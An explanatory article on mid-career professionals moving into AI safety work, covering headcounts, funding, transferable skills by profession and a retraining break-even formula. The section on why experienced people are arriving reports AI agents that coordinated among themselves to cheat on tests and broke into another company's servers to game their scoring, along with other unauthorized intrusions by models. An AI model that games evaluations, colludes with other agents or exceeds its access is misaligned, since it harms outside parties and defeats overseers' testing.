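# Mid-career transitions into AI safety from other professions

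## Who changes career into AI safety, and what work they move into

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its practitioners worry about harms such as losing control of AI systems that act on their own, and people using AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. The field employs computer scientists who run experiments on AI models, as well as lawyers, former civil servants and payroll staff at research groups. Some employers and job sites stretch the term to cover child protection on consumer apps or routine compliance, so counts of AI safety jobs depend on the definition used.

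An "experienced" or "mid-career" professional is someone with about eight or more years of work in another field. The eight-year cutoff is a convention, but by then a software engineer has often led projects, a lawyer has clients and a professor may have tenure, so each has something to lose by starting again.

A graduate taking a first job in AI safety forgoes little income and can usually move at short notice, whereas a mid-career entrant may have children, a mortgage and a partner with a job. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, tell applicants to Google DeepMind's safety team that most people will be most productive in San Francisco or London. For someone of 45, moving there is a family decision. A department head who changes field may also lose rank, and have to report to someone younger or go back to work that assistants used to do.

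People usually enter AI safety through a fellowship, a fixed-term and typically paid program in which they do a project under a mentor. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 online essay, argues that fellowships suit people early in their careers. An established professional would have to quit a job and take a large pay cut for three months of work, with no guarantee of a job afterward.

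People who retrain in mid-career have fewer working years left in which to benefit from it. For someone who retires at 67, two years of retraining take up about 5% of the remaining working years at age 24 and about 9% at age 45. But beliefs about how fast AI will advance can reverse this argument. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, thinks that loss of control over powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within 1 to 10 years. Anyone who accepts that forecast has reason to care less about the length of a career than about what a person can do in the next two or three years, which favors people who already know how to run a team or draft a statute.

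### Employers and kinds of work

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable models and employ teams to make them safer. Farquhar and Shah's team works on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. They say they aren't looking for one type of person, though the roles lean toward research science and research engineering.

Nonprofits study the risks and test models from outside the companies. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated after OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into another firm's servers in July 2026. Several governments have set up their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Alexander Berger, who runs the funder Coefficient Giving, told Smith that these institutes have had a hard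 time keeping staff (*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026).

University professors run research groups and train doctoral students. Think tanks turn research into proposals for legislators and officials. Funders choose which projects to fund and hire grantmakers to find and judge them. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. One of its managing directors estimates, in 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

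Most of these employers need several kinds of work. Researchers design experiments to learn how models behave, whether they deceive their users, and what training prevents deception. Engineers build the software that runs those experiments, including the sealed environments meant to stop an agent from reaching the internet. Policy staff draft laws, standards and company rules, and explain technical findings to the people who will vote on those drafts. Security specialists protect models from theft and look for vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit to break in or a model could exploit to escape.

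Generalists do operations, management, communications, finance and program work. *A proposed strategy* lists communications, operations and management among the roles the field needs most, and experienced people have often spent years in those jobs. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* also includes AI hardware and fieldbuilding among its career paths. Fieldbuilding is recruiting, training and connecting people who might work on AI safety, and much of it is generalist work.

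### How many people, and how much money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed public headcount, estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its author had estimated 400 for 2022, which implies growth of about 40% a year. Part of that increase probably comes from counting more organizations, since the 2025 count includes policy institutes that already had staff in 2022. The author's fitted curve for technical staff alone rises by 21% a year.

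The count is based on a list of more than a hundred organizations and estimates of each one's staff numbers from its website. It leaves out academics who work on safety but don't belong to a listed group. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 people, but a member of its staff thought 18 was closer. It gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them did work relevant to the risks from highly advanced AI.

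The count looks weakest for the AI companies. It puts about 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), gives a figure of roughly 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at those three companies and xAI. About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI. Neither figure has a firm definition of a safety job, which alone could explain much of the gap between 105 and 373.

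If we use Olson's figure for the companies and assume one year of 20% to 40% growth in the rest of the 2025 count, we get roughly 1,600 to 1,800 people in late 2026. Including the missing academics would raise this rough estimate. *A proposed strategy* gives a wider range, from 1,100 to a few thousand. The field is small on any of these numbers, and the same essay compares it with the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000 employees.

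Job advertisements suggest faster growth than the headcounts do, but they cover a broader market. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) that LinkedIn had found a 91% rise in AI safety postings over twelve months. The article's examples of these jobs include child-safety policy roles at Google and Anthropic.

Funding for AI safety has grown faster than staff. Donors gave around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. Coefficient's sums cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. 80,000 Hours puts the 2025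 total at over $400 million, a figure Coefficient supplied privately. Grants for AI policy may account for the difference.

Funders often spread a commitment over several years, so yearly spending is lower than the announced totals. Redwood Research's latest grant, of more than $70 million, covers two years, and a $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI covers three. Even so, one funder's commitments will have risen about sixfold in two years, and no estimate shows the workforce growing nearly that fast.

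More funding may follow. The OpenAI Foundation promises at least $1 billion over a year in its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). That sum also covers curing diseases and the effects of AI on jobs, so only part of it will go to AI resilience, the program in which OpenAI places model safety. Berger told Smith that if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned, their owners and staff could give away around $40 billion a year to causes of every kind. That projection assumes that the listings succeed and donors spend quickly, and nobody knows what share AI safety would get.

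### Why experienced people are arriving now

The July 2026 incident made people who had never followed the field aware of the risks. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had set its agents a series of hacking exercises, about a third of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and looked for a way to cheat. About 700 then took part in a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find details that would help them fool the scoring. Anthropic soon disclosed three intrusions by its own models, and the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorized actions against real targets during its tests. In a YouGov poll that September, half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race.

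Public concern about AI does not necessarily lead people to apply for jobs in AI safety. *A proposed strategy* asserts that more people than ever took an interest in AI safety after the attack, but gives no numbers. An open letter signed in July is better evidence of concern among people with relevant skills. In it, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development, although signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than leaving a job.

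Layoffs are a second reason people change careers. In early November, the DeFoor Report's *AI and Jobs* (2026) collected headlines about layoffs, including 1,271 jobs affected at the design company Canva, one worker in ten at the software firm SUSE, and cuts at Google. In government, the closest example is the US foreign aid agency, USAID, whose programs Berger described to Smith as "catastrophically cut." The evidence linking these cuts to AI safety is testimony, including 2026 interviews with professionals changing careers, some of whom saw colleagues from government and large technology firms looking for work with a mission.

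A weak general job market also increases the number of applications, regardless of what people think about AI. US job openings fell to 7.08 million in August 2026, a five-month low, and Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, reports that monthly hiring was close to its lowest in ten years, excluding the pandemic. The 30% increase is relative to the years before the pandemic, and many applicants now use AI to tailor their résumés. An AI safety employer that receives many applications may therefore be seeing the same increase as other employers.

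Organizations in the field also encourage outsiders to join. Coefficient Giving tells them that the field needs many more people like those already in it, and 80,000 Hours urges readers to change career, naming cybersecurity, policy and operations among the skills in demand. Both have an interest in recruitment, and Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder. But some organizations have now backed this appeal with programs. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) had added two for senior people by early November: the Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

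### A shortage of people and a queue at the door

Employers say they lack experienced staff. Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and in 2025 hiring managers told MATS, a research fellowship program, that senior researchers were scarce. But experienced applicants say they cannot get into the field. *A proposed strategy* mentions "countless stories" of mid-career people trying and struggling, and the professionals interviewed in 2026 described months of applications and courses that often led to no job.

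In its career review of grantmaking, 80,000 Hours reports that the field will need dozens of new grantmakers, but that even entry-level posts are hard to get because funders set a high bar for anyone who will hand out millions of dollars.

Both complaints can be accurate. An organization may want someone who has managed researchers and also has context, meaning a working knowledge of the field's priorities, organizations, people and arguments. If three hundred people apply but each has only one of the two, the job stays unfilled. Employers and recruiters may also be overlooking suitable people. When 80,000 Hours (2026) runs searches for employers, roughly half the people who get the job were never in its candidate database. This could mean that recruiters don't know about some good candidates, or that employers end up choosing people they already know.

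Some of the difficulty may be useful. A commenter on *A proposed strategy* argued that a demanding route selects for commitment, but conceded that family obligations stop some people however committed they are. An applicant's best response depends on the cause of the difficulty. Studying can help someone who lacks context, but an applicant whose experience employers misread will gain little from another course, and may do better to present that experience differently or find work that does not depend on being hired.

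## Working out which experience transfers, profession by profession

Job titles are a poor guide to what an experienced professional can bring to AI safety. One head of operations may have run warehouses while another handled payroll and visas for a research group, and only the second has done the work a small AI safety nonprofit needs. Auditing experience instead means splitting a past job into four parts and checking each against current job advertisements.

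Subject knowledge is what a person knows about a field, such as Delaware company law or the layout of a data center. Technique is what they can do, such as cross-examine a witness or trace a fault through a system's logs. Judgment about people and institutions includes knowing which official can quietly block a proposal, or which candidate will cope without a manager. Relationships are connections with people who would take their call.

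People who change jobs usually keep their skills, but they often lose relationships that depended on their employer. For example, a journalist who always returns a bank press officer's calls may lose interest once the officer leaves the bank. Subject knowledge is useful only if the new job deals with the same subject.

The audit has five steps:

1. Choose two or three pieces of work from the past five years and write down what you did in each, without job titles or the employer's jargon.
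2. Sort every item into one of the four parts.
3. Collect ten to twenty current advertisements for one kind of role, and separate what the employers require from what they would merely like.
4. Next to each requirement, write the item that meets it and some evidence that a stranger could check. Cross out items that depended on something you would leave behind, such as a large budget, a famous brand or one country's law.
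5. Divide the unmet requirements into those that reading or a course could fill and those that take practice.

A bank compliance manager who got forty branches to follow a new rule will find few AI safety employers who want their knowledge of banking rules. But an AI company with a safety policy to put into effect could use the manager's technique for writing procedures that busy staff follow. The manager also knows how branches appear to comply while carrying on as before, and someone drafting AI rules may lack that judgment. The manager's contacts at the banking regulator matter only if the new job concerns AI in finance.

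Finding enough advertisements can take a while. Uladzislau Linnik, who ran operations and finance for architecture and IT consultancies before trying to enter AI safety, searched four job boards for five weeks in August and September 2025 and found 25 generalist positions that fitted his skills. He describes the search in Linnik and Ismaili (2026), *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, a small interview study of hiring for operations and management roles. The study also found that organizations disagree about what they want from generalists, so an advertisement may describe the job badly, and talking to someone who does the work is a useful check.

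Applicants can also use the finished audit to prepare for interviews. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, advises applicants for non-technical roles to prepare to discuss their past career and how they would approach problems in the new job.

### What employers told MATS in late 2025

The fullest recent account of what AI safety employers want is a MATS study for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms and government bodies. The study updates one from 2024, for which yams, Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews.

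Teichman reports impressions and gives no counts for most findings. He mainly covered technical work, and his conclusions about governance are weaker because he held fewer interviews about it. MATS also wanted to learn how programs like its own should prepare people for jobs. Most of its findings concern junior researchers, so they apply only indirectly to someone with twenty years in another profession.

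The main shortage was of people who could supervise. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, so even an organization with enough money may be unable to take on more of them. Employers therefore looked for people who could work alone from the start, and relied heavily on references from colleagues who had worked with a candidate. Some larger organizations could have supervised more staff, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

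Interviewees described two kinds of technical safety work at the AI companies. Researchers test new ideas, and implementation engineers add the successful ones to the company's products. An implementation engineer might have to make a model produce less harmful output without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS, nobody can study this work outside the companies, and it takes senior software engineering skills that usually come from years in industry. But the companies fill most of these jobs from their existing engineering staff.

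Interviewees also thought AI coding tools were making experience more valuable, because experienced engineers noticed and corrected a tool's bad designs, whereas junior engineers often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical tasks and more people with good judgment who could deal with others and direct AI systems. They also reported growing demand for people who manage projects across organizations and turn research into action, especially in policy. These are forecasts, and when a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, MATS had not formally checked.

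### Two meanings of "senior"

MATS uses "senior" in two senses, so the shortage of senior people is not necessarily good news for every senior professional. The scarce supervisors are senior in safety research. They can set a research agenda and tell a junior colleague whether an experiment is worth running. The implementation engineers are senior in software, and could have gained that experience at a bank or an airline. A retailer's vice-president of engineering may be highly qualified in software but a beginner in safety research.

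The shortage of supervisors does not automatically favor people who are senior in other fields. Hiring one could even worsen the shortage for a while, since the newcomer also needs someone to explain the research. The demand for production engineers suits outsiders, but AI companies mostly fill these jobs by promoting or transferring their own employees. An outside engineer might have to take an ordinary job at an AI company and try to move into safety work later. That could mean helping to speed up the technology they are worried about, with no guarantee of a transfer.

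Linnik and Ismaili offer better evidence for outsiders. Several of their interviewees wanted people who know how businesses and government institutions work and can talk to those who don't share the field's vocabulary. Linnik and Ismaili call seniority a proxy for this experience. Their evidence is seven interviews and one written response, mostly from fieldbuilding and governance groups. Both authors were also trying to enter the field themselves.

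Whether an experienced manager could relieve the overworked supervisors depends on how far supervision can be divided. It involves deciding what is worth studying and keeping the project and the person on track. Programs already separate these jobs to some extent. MATS's *Research Manager* advertisement describes the daily work as talking to fellows and their mentors about what a project needs, which may include commenting on papers or making sure there is a workable plan. One of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees thought that a strong project manager without a research background would struggle in such a role. Another thought that the context could be learned in weeks and that seniority matters more, but nobody has tested which of them is right.

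An applicant who sees "senior" in a job advertisement should find out what the person hired would supervise in the first month. If that is research, years of management elsewhere will not be enough.

### Software and security engineers

Software engineers can apply to be research engineers, who build and run experiments, or to do implementation work at an AI company. They can also apply for management posts. For example, Built In SF's *Transluce* page lists a post for a vice-president of engineering to build the engineering function at Transluce, a research group with 20 employees.

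Technique carries over best. MATS's interviewees wanted engineers who can navigate a large production codebase, understand existing infrastructure quickly and coordinate with other teams. Few people can practice this on their own, but an engineer with ten years at a large firm has probably done it every week. Research engineer jobs can also require less machine learning than applicants expect, with advertisements listing solid software experience and Python as requirements and a library such as PyTorch as a preference.

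An engineer's sense of what makes a good product is less useful in research. A product team can see whether customers use a feature, but an experiment can run perfectly and still answer an unimportant question. MATS found that employers prized "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and keep a project to a sensible size, and called it the hardest skill to develop. Engineers moving into research roles need to develop some of it, along with a working knowledge of how developers train and test models.

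Security engineers have knowledge that the field wants. Hazell listed the kinds of people he hoped would apply to the funder now called Coefficient Giving for money to change career (*AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, 2023). They included a security specialist from a large technology company who could protect AI systems from theft, and a chip or cloud-computing engineer who could work on hardware-based policies. The list is three years old and describes possible grant applicants, which is weaker evidence of demand than an advertised job. But the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have made security more pressing.

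A security engineer's habits of incident response, logging and limiting access should carry over almost intact. In AI safety, however, the system being secured may itself try to break out, so the engineer can't assume that the threat is a person on the outside. The engineer also needs to learn how AI agents behave when a task is blocked and what access those agents have during training and testing.

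### Lawyers

Tyler Whitmer spent more than 15 years at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, first as an associate and then as a partner. He now runs Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026) describes as the first nonprofit to take legal action, including lawsuits, specifically for safe AI development. According to Bite-Sized Business Law's *The Profit Problem*, LASST tracks relevant cases and files amicus briefs (arguments submitted to a court by an outside party). Both tasks would be familiar to a commercial litigator.

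His work on OpenAI depended on specialized legal knowledge. In 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, a May 2025 interview, Whitmer explained what could change if OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company with a stated public mission. At the time, the nonprofit managed the business directly and could stop the release of an unsafe model. Under the new structure, it might only be able to elect directors, and Delaware law would require those directors to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. In the more than ten years since Delaware created this type of company, there had been no reported case of a shareholder successfully suing to enforce its public mission.

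Whitmer and others set out these arguments in open letters to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit. A speaker biography from the Berkman Klein Center credits the letters with helping to win major concessions from OpenAI, but a biography is weak evidence, and other pressures were also at work. Still, Whitmer was able to use his existing knowledge as a lawyer with little retraining. His case doesn't show that employers hire such lawyers, because he founded the organization he runs.

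*What lawyers can do for AI safety* (2026), an essay by a barrister with over a decade in litigation and human rights, lists work that lawyers could do, including drafting laws and standards and designing ways to monitor compliance. The barrister is also designing tests of AI models in criminal law, and wonders whether courtroom skills such as cross-examination could help to test models and whether such tests should have standards of proof. These last two ideas are still speculative. At first, the barrister struggled with the amount of information about AI and with telling what mattered.

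In-house counsel and privacy lawyers know what happens after a law passes, according to *AI safety policy needs to train legal practitioners* (2026), by the head of legal at EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI systems. Companies often hand AI governance to their privacy and legal staff, who have seen from the inside how a business avoids complying. In one industry survey quoted in the piece, more than half of the respondents designing AI governance were building it on top of a privacy program. But those staff often know little about AI safety, so they need to learn how models work, how they fail, and what a "low risk" label on an AI agent can conceal.

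Lawyers may also need to stop treating compliance as the goal. One commenter on the EquiStamp essay argued that suing AI companies pushes them to defend themselves on paper instead of working out whether their systems are safe. Others replied that companies are unlikely to do better without legal pressure. The first commenter also thought that experienced people too often apply their old methods unchanged, and should rethink from scratch how their skills apply.

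### Civil servants and policy staff

Government work is the outside experience that most clearly matches an unmet need in MATS's study. Employers told Teichman that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. They said people develop a sense of political timing and of how to get something through a bureaucracy by working in government, and can't learn it from reading alone. They also wanted people who can work with opponents and accept a partial win. This finding is tentative because there were few governance interviews, but it is at least about experience that people gain outside AI safety.

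In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a former software developer recalls hoping to help researchers and policymakers understand each other. The developer had no good answer to a question on one application about which area of AI governance they had worked on with the most impact.

Conrad Stosz was director of AI at the White House Office of Management and Budget when he joined the US AI Safety Institute on a temporary assignment in April 2024. In August he became its permanent head of policy, MeriTalk reported. GovExec's *Conrad Stosz Bio* lists earlier work as an AI policy adviser in the Defense Department and for the House intelligence committee, where he oversaw a multi-billion-dollar program and developed legislation on AI and cybersecurity. He already knew AI, policy drafting and the institutions, so he had little new to learn. An official from a transport or tax department would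 know the drafting and the institutions but would need to learn about AI.

The temporary assignment let Stosz try the work before committing to it, which few private employers can offer. Peter Wallich moved the other way, from senior AI risk adviser at the UK AI Security Institute to his current job as senior research program manager at Constellation, a US nonprofit. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that training he developed with a colleague reached more than 400 civil servants. At Constellation he manages the relaunch of a fellowship for AI safety researchers. He already worked on AI risk in government, so he didn't change fields, but he still uses the same ability to run programs and explain AI to people who are new to it.

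Advocacy groups also hire people for their contacts. The *Team* page of Americans for Responsible Innovation lists a former congressman and under secretary of the Army as president, and a senator's former chief of staff as head of government affairs. Think tanks have senior posts too. GovAI, which studies AI policy, is advertising for a *Head of US Policy* to expand its Washington research team from six people to potentially dozens.

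Officials who leave government lose their formal authority. A think tank can recommend a rule but can't issue one, so they must persuade people they might once have instructed. Their political contacts also become less useful as administrations change and staff move on, and knowledge of Congress helps only a little in Brussels. Most will need to learn enough about the technical research to recognize when a finding should change a policy and when it is too uncertain.

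### Managers and operations staff

For managers and operations staff, how much experience transfers depends largely on how many of the job's decisions require knowledge of AI safety. In 2026, MATS advertised for a *Recruiting Lead* who could build a hiring process that fills more than 40 roles a year. A recruiter who has done that at a software company has already done most of the job. MATS also advertised for a *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* to find mentors and propose how to divide fellows among them. That job requires "real taste about AI safety research and the people doing it." A program manager from a software company would probably spend the first months learning who the researchers are and why they disagree.

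Several people have made the easier kind of move. Joping Chai manages people and operations at Apollo Research, a London group that studies deception by AI models, according to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an event page from the training organization BlueDot Impact. Chai came from outside the AI safety community, after jobs at the consultancy BCG X, the online retailer Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division. Yordanos Asmare leads people operations at the research group FAR.AI after more than a decade in hiring and operations at startups, investment firms and nonprofits. The Center for AI Safety hired Josué Estrada, an experienced manager in philanthropy and technology, as chief operating officer.

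These appointments show that the move is possible, but not how many similar applicants failed. Linnik himself had set up departments and managed people in several businesses in former Soviet countries, but found that this experience didn't transfer directly to nonprofit operations in Europe, Britain or the United States. His management background wasn't enough for program or research management either. Employment law and accounting rules differ between countries, and hiring managers did not know the firms he had worked for.

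The type of employer may matter more than the number of years worked. Among Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees, the person who had done the most hiring thought nonprofit experience was the strongest sign of a good operations candidate, ahead of both AI safety and business experience. Nonprofits have their own compliance duties and depend on funding that has to be renewed each cycle. This is one person's opinion, but applicants from companies could act on it by joining a charity's board or helping with its budget before they apply.

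Managers from large organizations may also have to work without the systems they used to rely on. One interviewee joined a six-year-old group that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to ask former staff. Another was used to judging work by revenue and product performance, and found no equivalent measures. Someone who has built an operations function from nothing is better prepared for this than someone who has maintained a good one.

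Several interviewees said that newcomers need only weeks to learn the context, and they gave an example. One organization hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to manage its relations with other institutions, and reported a large gain in efficiency. But a commenter who had run a small AI safety group doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring. He thought an accountant might do well without understanding the field's strategy, but that an organization would have to limit the promotion of a generalist who didn't understand it. An applicant's audit of their experience therefore includes whether it would prepare them for the next, more senior job.

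### Communications and finance professionals

Apollo Research has advertised for a head of communications with seven or eight years of senior experience, including in handling crises, which is hard to get inside a young field. Policy groups need communicators too. MATS's interviewees said governance work is largely explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports. Hazell's list also included people suited to journalism who wanted to write about AI.

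A communications specialist's knowledge of what makes a story, how to brief a spokesperson and when to keep quiet should carry over, but a habit of playing down uncertainty will not. Researchers in this field expect each other to say how sure they are and why. The specialist must also learn enough about the research to notice when a press release overstates what an experiment found. One way to test this is to write a one-page summary of a recent safety paper and ask one of its authors what the summary gets wrong.

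Finance professionals will find fewer finance-only jobs, since small groups often combine finance with other work. Transluce's listing for an operations generalist covers hiring, onboarding, internal systems and finance workflows. Budgeting, audit and cash-flow planning carry over. An accountant from a company may have to learn charity accounting, including how to track grants restricted to one project. Someone from a university's grants office would already know this.

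Investors sometimes consider grantmaking because both jobs involve judging people and plans on thin evidence. Unlike investors, who eventually learn whether a company made money, grantmakers may never find out whether a research project reduced a risk, so they need their own views about which research is worth doing.

### Specialized skills and knowledge of people

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes the Lateral Workshop, a three-day program in Berkeley for experienced professionals considering AI safety. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organized it as residents in a program for generalists. They think professionals sometimes misjudge their own skills. In their view, many specialized technical skills are less useful in AI safety than their owners expect, while an unspoken understanding of how people think and behave does carry over. They had spoken with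 professionals trying to make the move, but gave no figures or cases to support this claim.

Lifland and Brinton's view fits the evidence about government well, since employers mostly wanted unwritten knowledge from former officials. It also fits the successful hire in institutional relations. But Whitmer's contribution depended on knowing Delaware law, and the AI companies' implementation teams need engineers with a specialized skill. Linnik's years of managing people did not get him into program management. Lifland and Brinton invited applicants with backgrounds in cybersecurity, hardware, law and finance, so they can't have meant that specialized skills are worthless.

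A specialized skill tends to carry over when AI safety organizations have the kind of work it was developed for. For example, they need to protect servers and negotiate contracts, but they don't need to value oil wells. Knowledge of people is limited in the same way. A trial lawyer's feel for judges is valuable at LASST but much less so on a team of machine learning researchers, whose arguments and loyalties the lawyer would have to learn from scratch.

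Professionals may underrate this knowledge partly because it leaves little evidence. Someone who kept a failing team together has no certificate for it and nothing like an engineer's code to show. In an audit, the entry "good with people" is useless. A better entry describes a single incident, including what the person noticed before others did, how they responded, and who could confirm the result.

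## Choosing between retraining and using existing expertise

After auditing their past work, experienced professionals have to decide how many of the requirements they don't meet to work on before applying. They can retrain as technical researchers, or stay in their profession and learn enough about AI safety to practice it there. Many could also combine the two by learning one technical subject related to their work. For example, a security engineer might study how people attack AI models, and a lawyer might study how companies test them.

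### What each option requires

The times given here are rough planning figures for full-time study, not measurements.

Retraining as a researcher takes longest. A software engineer who writes Python every week and remembers some linear algebra and probability might need six to twelve months to learn how developers train models, reproduce a few published experiments and finish an original one. A lawyer or manager who has never programmed should allow at least two years. Employers may still not regard either of them as experienced. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with experienced researchers, who needed at least a year of technical AI safety work and a relevant paper to qualify. The 28 people recruited had an average of 2.5 years in the field.

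Adding context means reading about the main risks and what each organization does about them, then talking to people who do similar work in the field. This takes weeks or months, and most people can do it alongside a job. They need no prior knowledge beyond their own profession.

Combining existing expertise with some retraining might take three to six months. A security engineer already knows how attackers think but would need to learn about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or file that an AI model reads. A lawyer would need to learn what a test score can prove. Chen and colleagues found that when their agents improved a model on a single benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A lawyer who knows this would hesitate to draft a rule that lets a company pass by scoring well on one benchmark.

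Davidson (2026), who spent 18 years as an engineer and product leader, is trying to combine retraining with his existing expertise. He ran Expedia Group's platform for testing product changes, which had more than 500 experiments running at once. He thinks this experience transfers best to evaluating AI models, and in August 2026 he was taking a technical AI safety course to fill gaps in his knowledge. His backup plan is a software job in clean energy.

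### A worked example

The longer someone prepares, the fewer years they have left to use what they learned. A simple formula shows the trade-off:

Value = yearly contribution × (working horizon − preparation time)

A person's working horizon is the number of years left in which their work can make a difference. It ends when they retire or AI takes over the work, whichever comes first.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a professional can start using existing expertise after 0.25 years and then contributes 1.0 unit a year. If the same person retrains, they start after 1.5 years and contribute 1.6 units a year. With H as the working horizon, the two options are equal when:

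1.0 × (H − 0.25) = 1.6 × (H − 1.5)

This gives 0.6H = 2.15, so the two options break even at a horizon of about 3.6 years. Using existing expertise is worth more over a shorter horizon, and retraining over a longer one. The table adds a combined option that contributes 1.3 units a year after 0.5 years.

| Working horizon | Existing expertise | Combined option | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.75 | 1.95 | 0.80 |
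| 3 years | 2.75 | 3.25 | 2.40 |
| 5 years | 4.75 | 5.85 | 5.60 |
| 10 years | 9.75 | 12.35 | 13.60 |

With these numbers, the combined option is best for horizons between about 1.3 and 5.8 years.

The result depends heavily on the 1.6 figure. If retraining raised the yearly contribution only to 1.3, retraining would take 5.7 years to break even with using existing expertise, and at 1.1 it would take 14. Someone who would contribute less after retraining than they could now should not retrain, however long their horizon. A litigator with fifteen years' experience who becomes a beginner in machine learning could easily be in that position.

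The break-even point also depends on preparation time. If someone studies part-time and takes 3 years instead of 1.5, it moves to 7.6 years. A job search that adds six months to both options moves it only to 4.1 years.

### Short timelines, age and the risk of failure

Lermen (2026) collected forecasts from people at AI companies who expect human researchers to matter for only a short time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that AI research and development will happen without human involvement by the end of that year. If human research stopped mattering in two years, retraining would be worth less than half as much as existing expertise. But Lermen cautions that readers should consider the context of commercial labs' public statements, and the researchers interviewed in another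 study he cites disagreed about the timing.

The number of useful years left can also differ between professions. Courts and legislatures may still need human lawyers after AI has taken over most experiments. If a researcher had two useful years left and a lawyer had five, a lawyer who retrained as a researcher would exchange 4.75 units for 0.8.

People who are unsure about timelines should average the results across the horizons they consider plausible, rather than put their middle guess into the formula. For someone who sees an even chance of a two-year horizon and a fifteen-year one, existing expertise is worth 8.25 units on average and retraining 11.2. Retraining scores higher because the long horizon contributes so much to the average. However, this counts a year of work in 2040 as much as a year in 2027. Anyone who thinks the next few years will decide how AI turns out should give the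 early years more weight, which favors starting soon.

Age matters less than many applicants fear. Someone of 50 who plans to work until 67 has 17 years left, far more than the 3.6 years needed to break even on retraining. Based on age alone, retraining would stop paying off at about 63.

The risk that retraining fails matters much more. Suppose that someone who fails goes back to their existing expertise and needs another three months to start. Retraining then breaks even at 4.7 years with a 70% chance of success, 6.1 years with a 50% chance, and 11 years with a 25% chance. Someone who would end up with no AI safety work after failing would need almost 12 years to break even with a 70% chance of success, and would never break even with a chance of 62.5% or below. People who retrain can therefore limit the harm from failing by keeping a professional license current and staying in touch with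 former colleagues.

The chance of success is hard to estimate. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that admission is nearly as competitive as Harvard's. A plan that depends on one fellowship is therefore risky. But MATS mainly serves people early in their careers, so an experienced engineer's chances could be better or worse than the average applicant's.

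### Evidence from older workers who retrained

Labor economists have studied retraining mostly among people who lost their jobs. *The Impact of Community College Retraining on Older Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) follows workers in Washington State who lost jobs in the early 1990s. Workers aged 35 or over were less likely than younger ones to take community college courses, but those who took them gained about as much in quarterly earnings as younger workers did. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that a year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 7% for older men and 10% for older women.

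This is evidence that people over 35 can benefit from study. But the same quarterly gain adds up to less for a 55-year-old, who has fewer years left to work. The gains are also far smaller than the 60% in the worked example. Earnings are a poor measure of contribution to AI safety, since someone can do more useful work for less pay, but the comparison is a reason to doubt any plan that needs a very large improvement.

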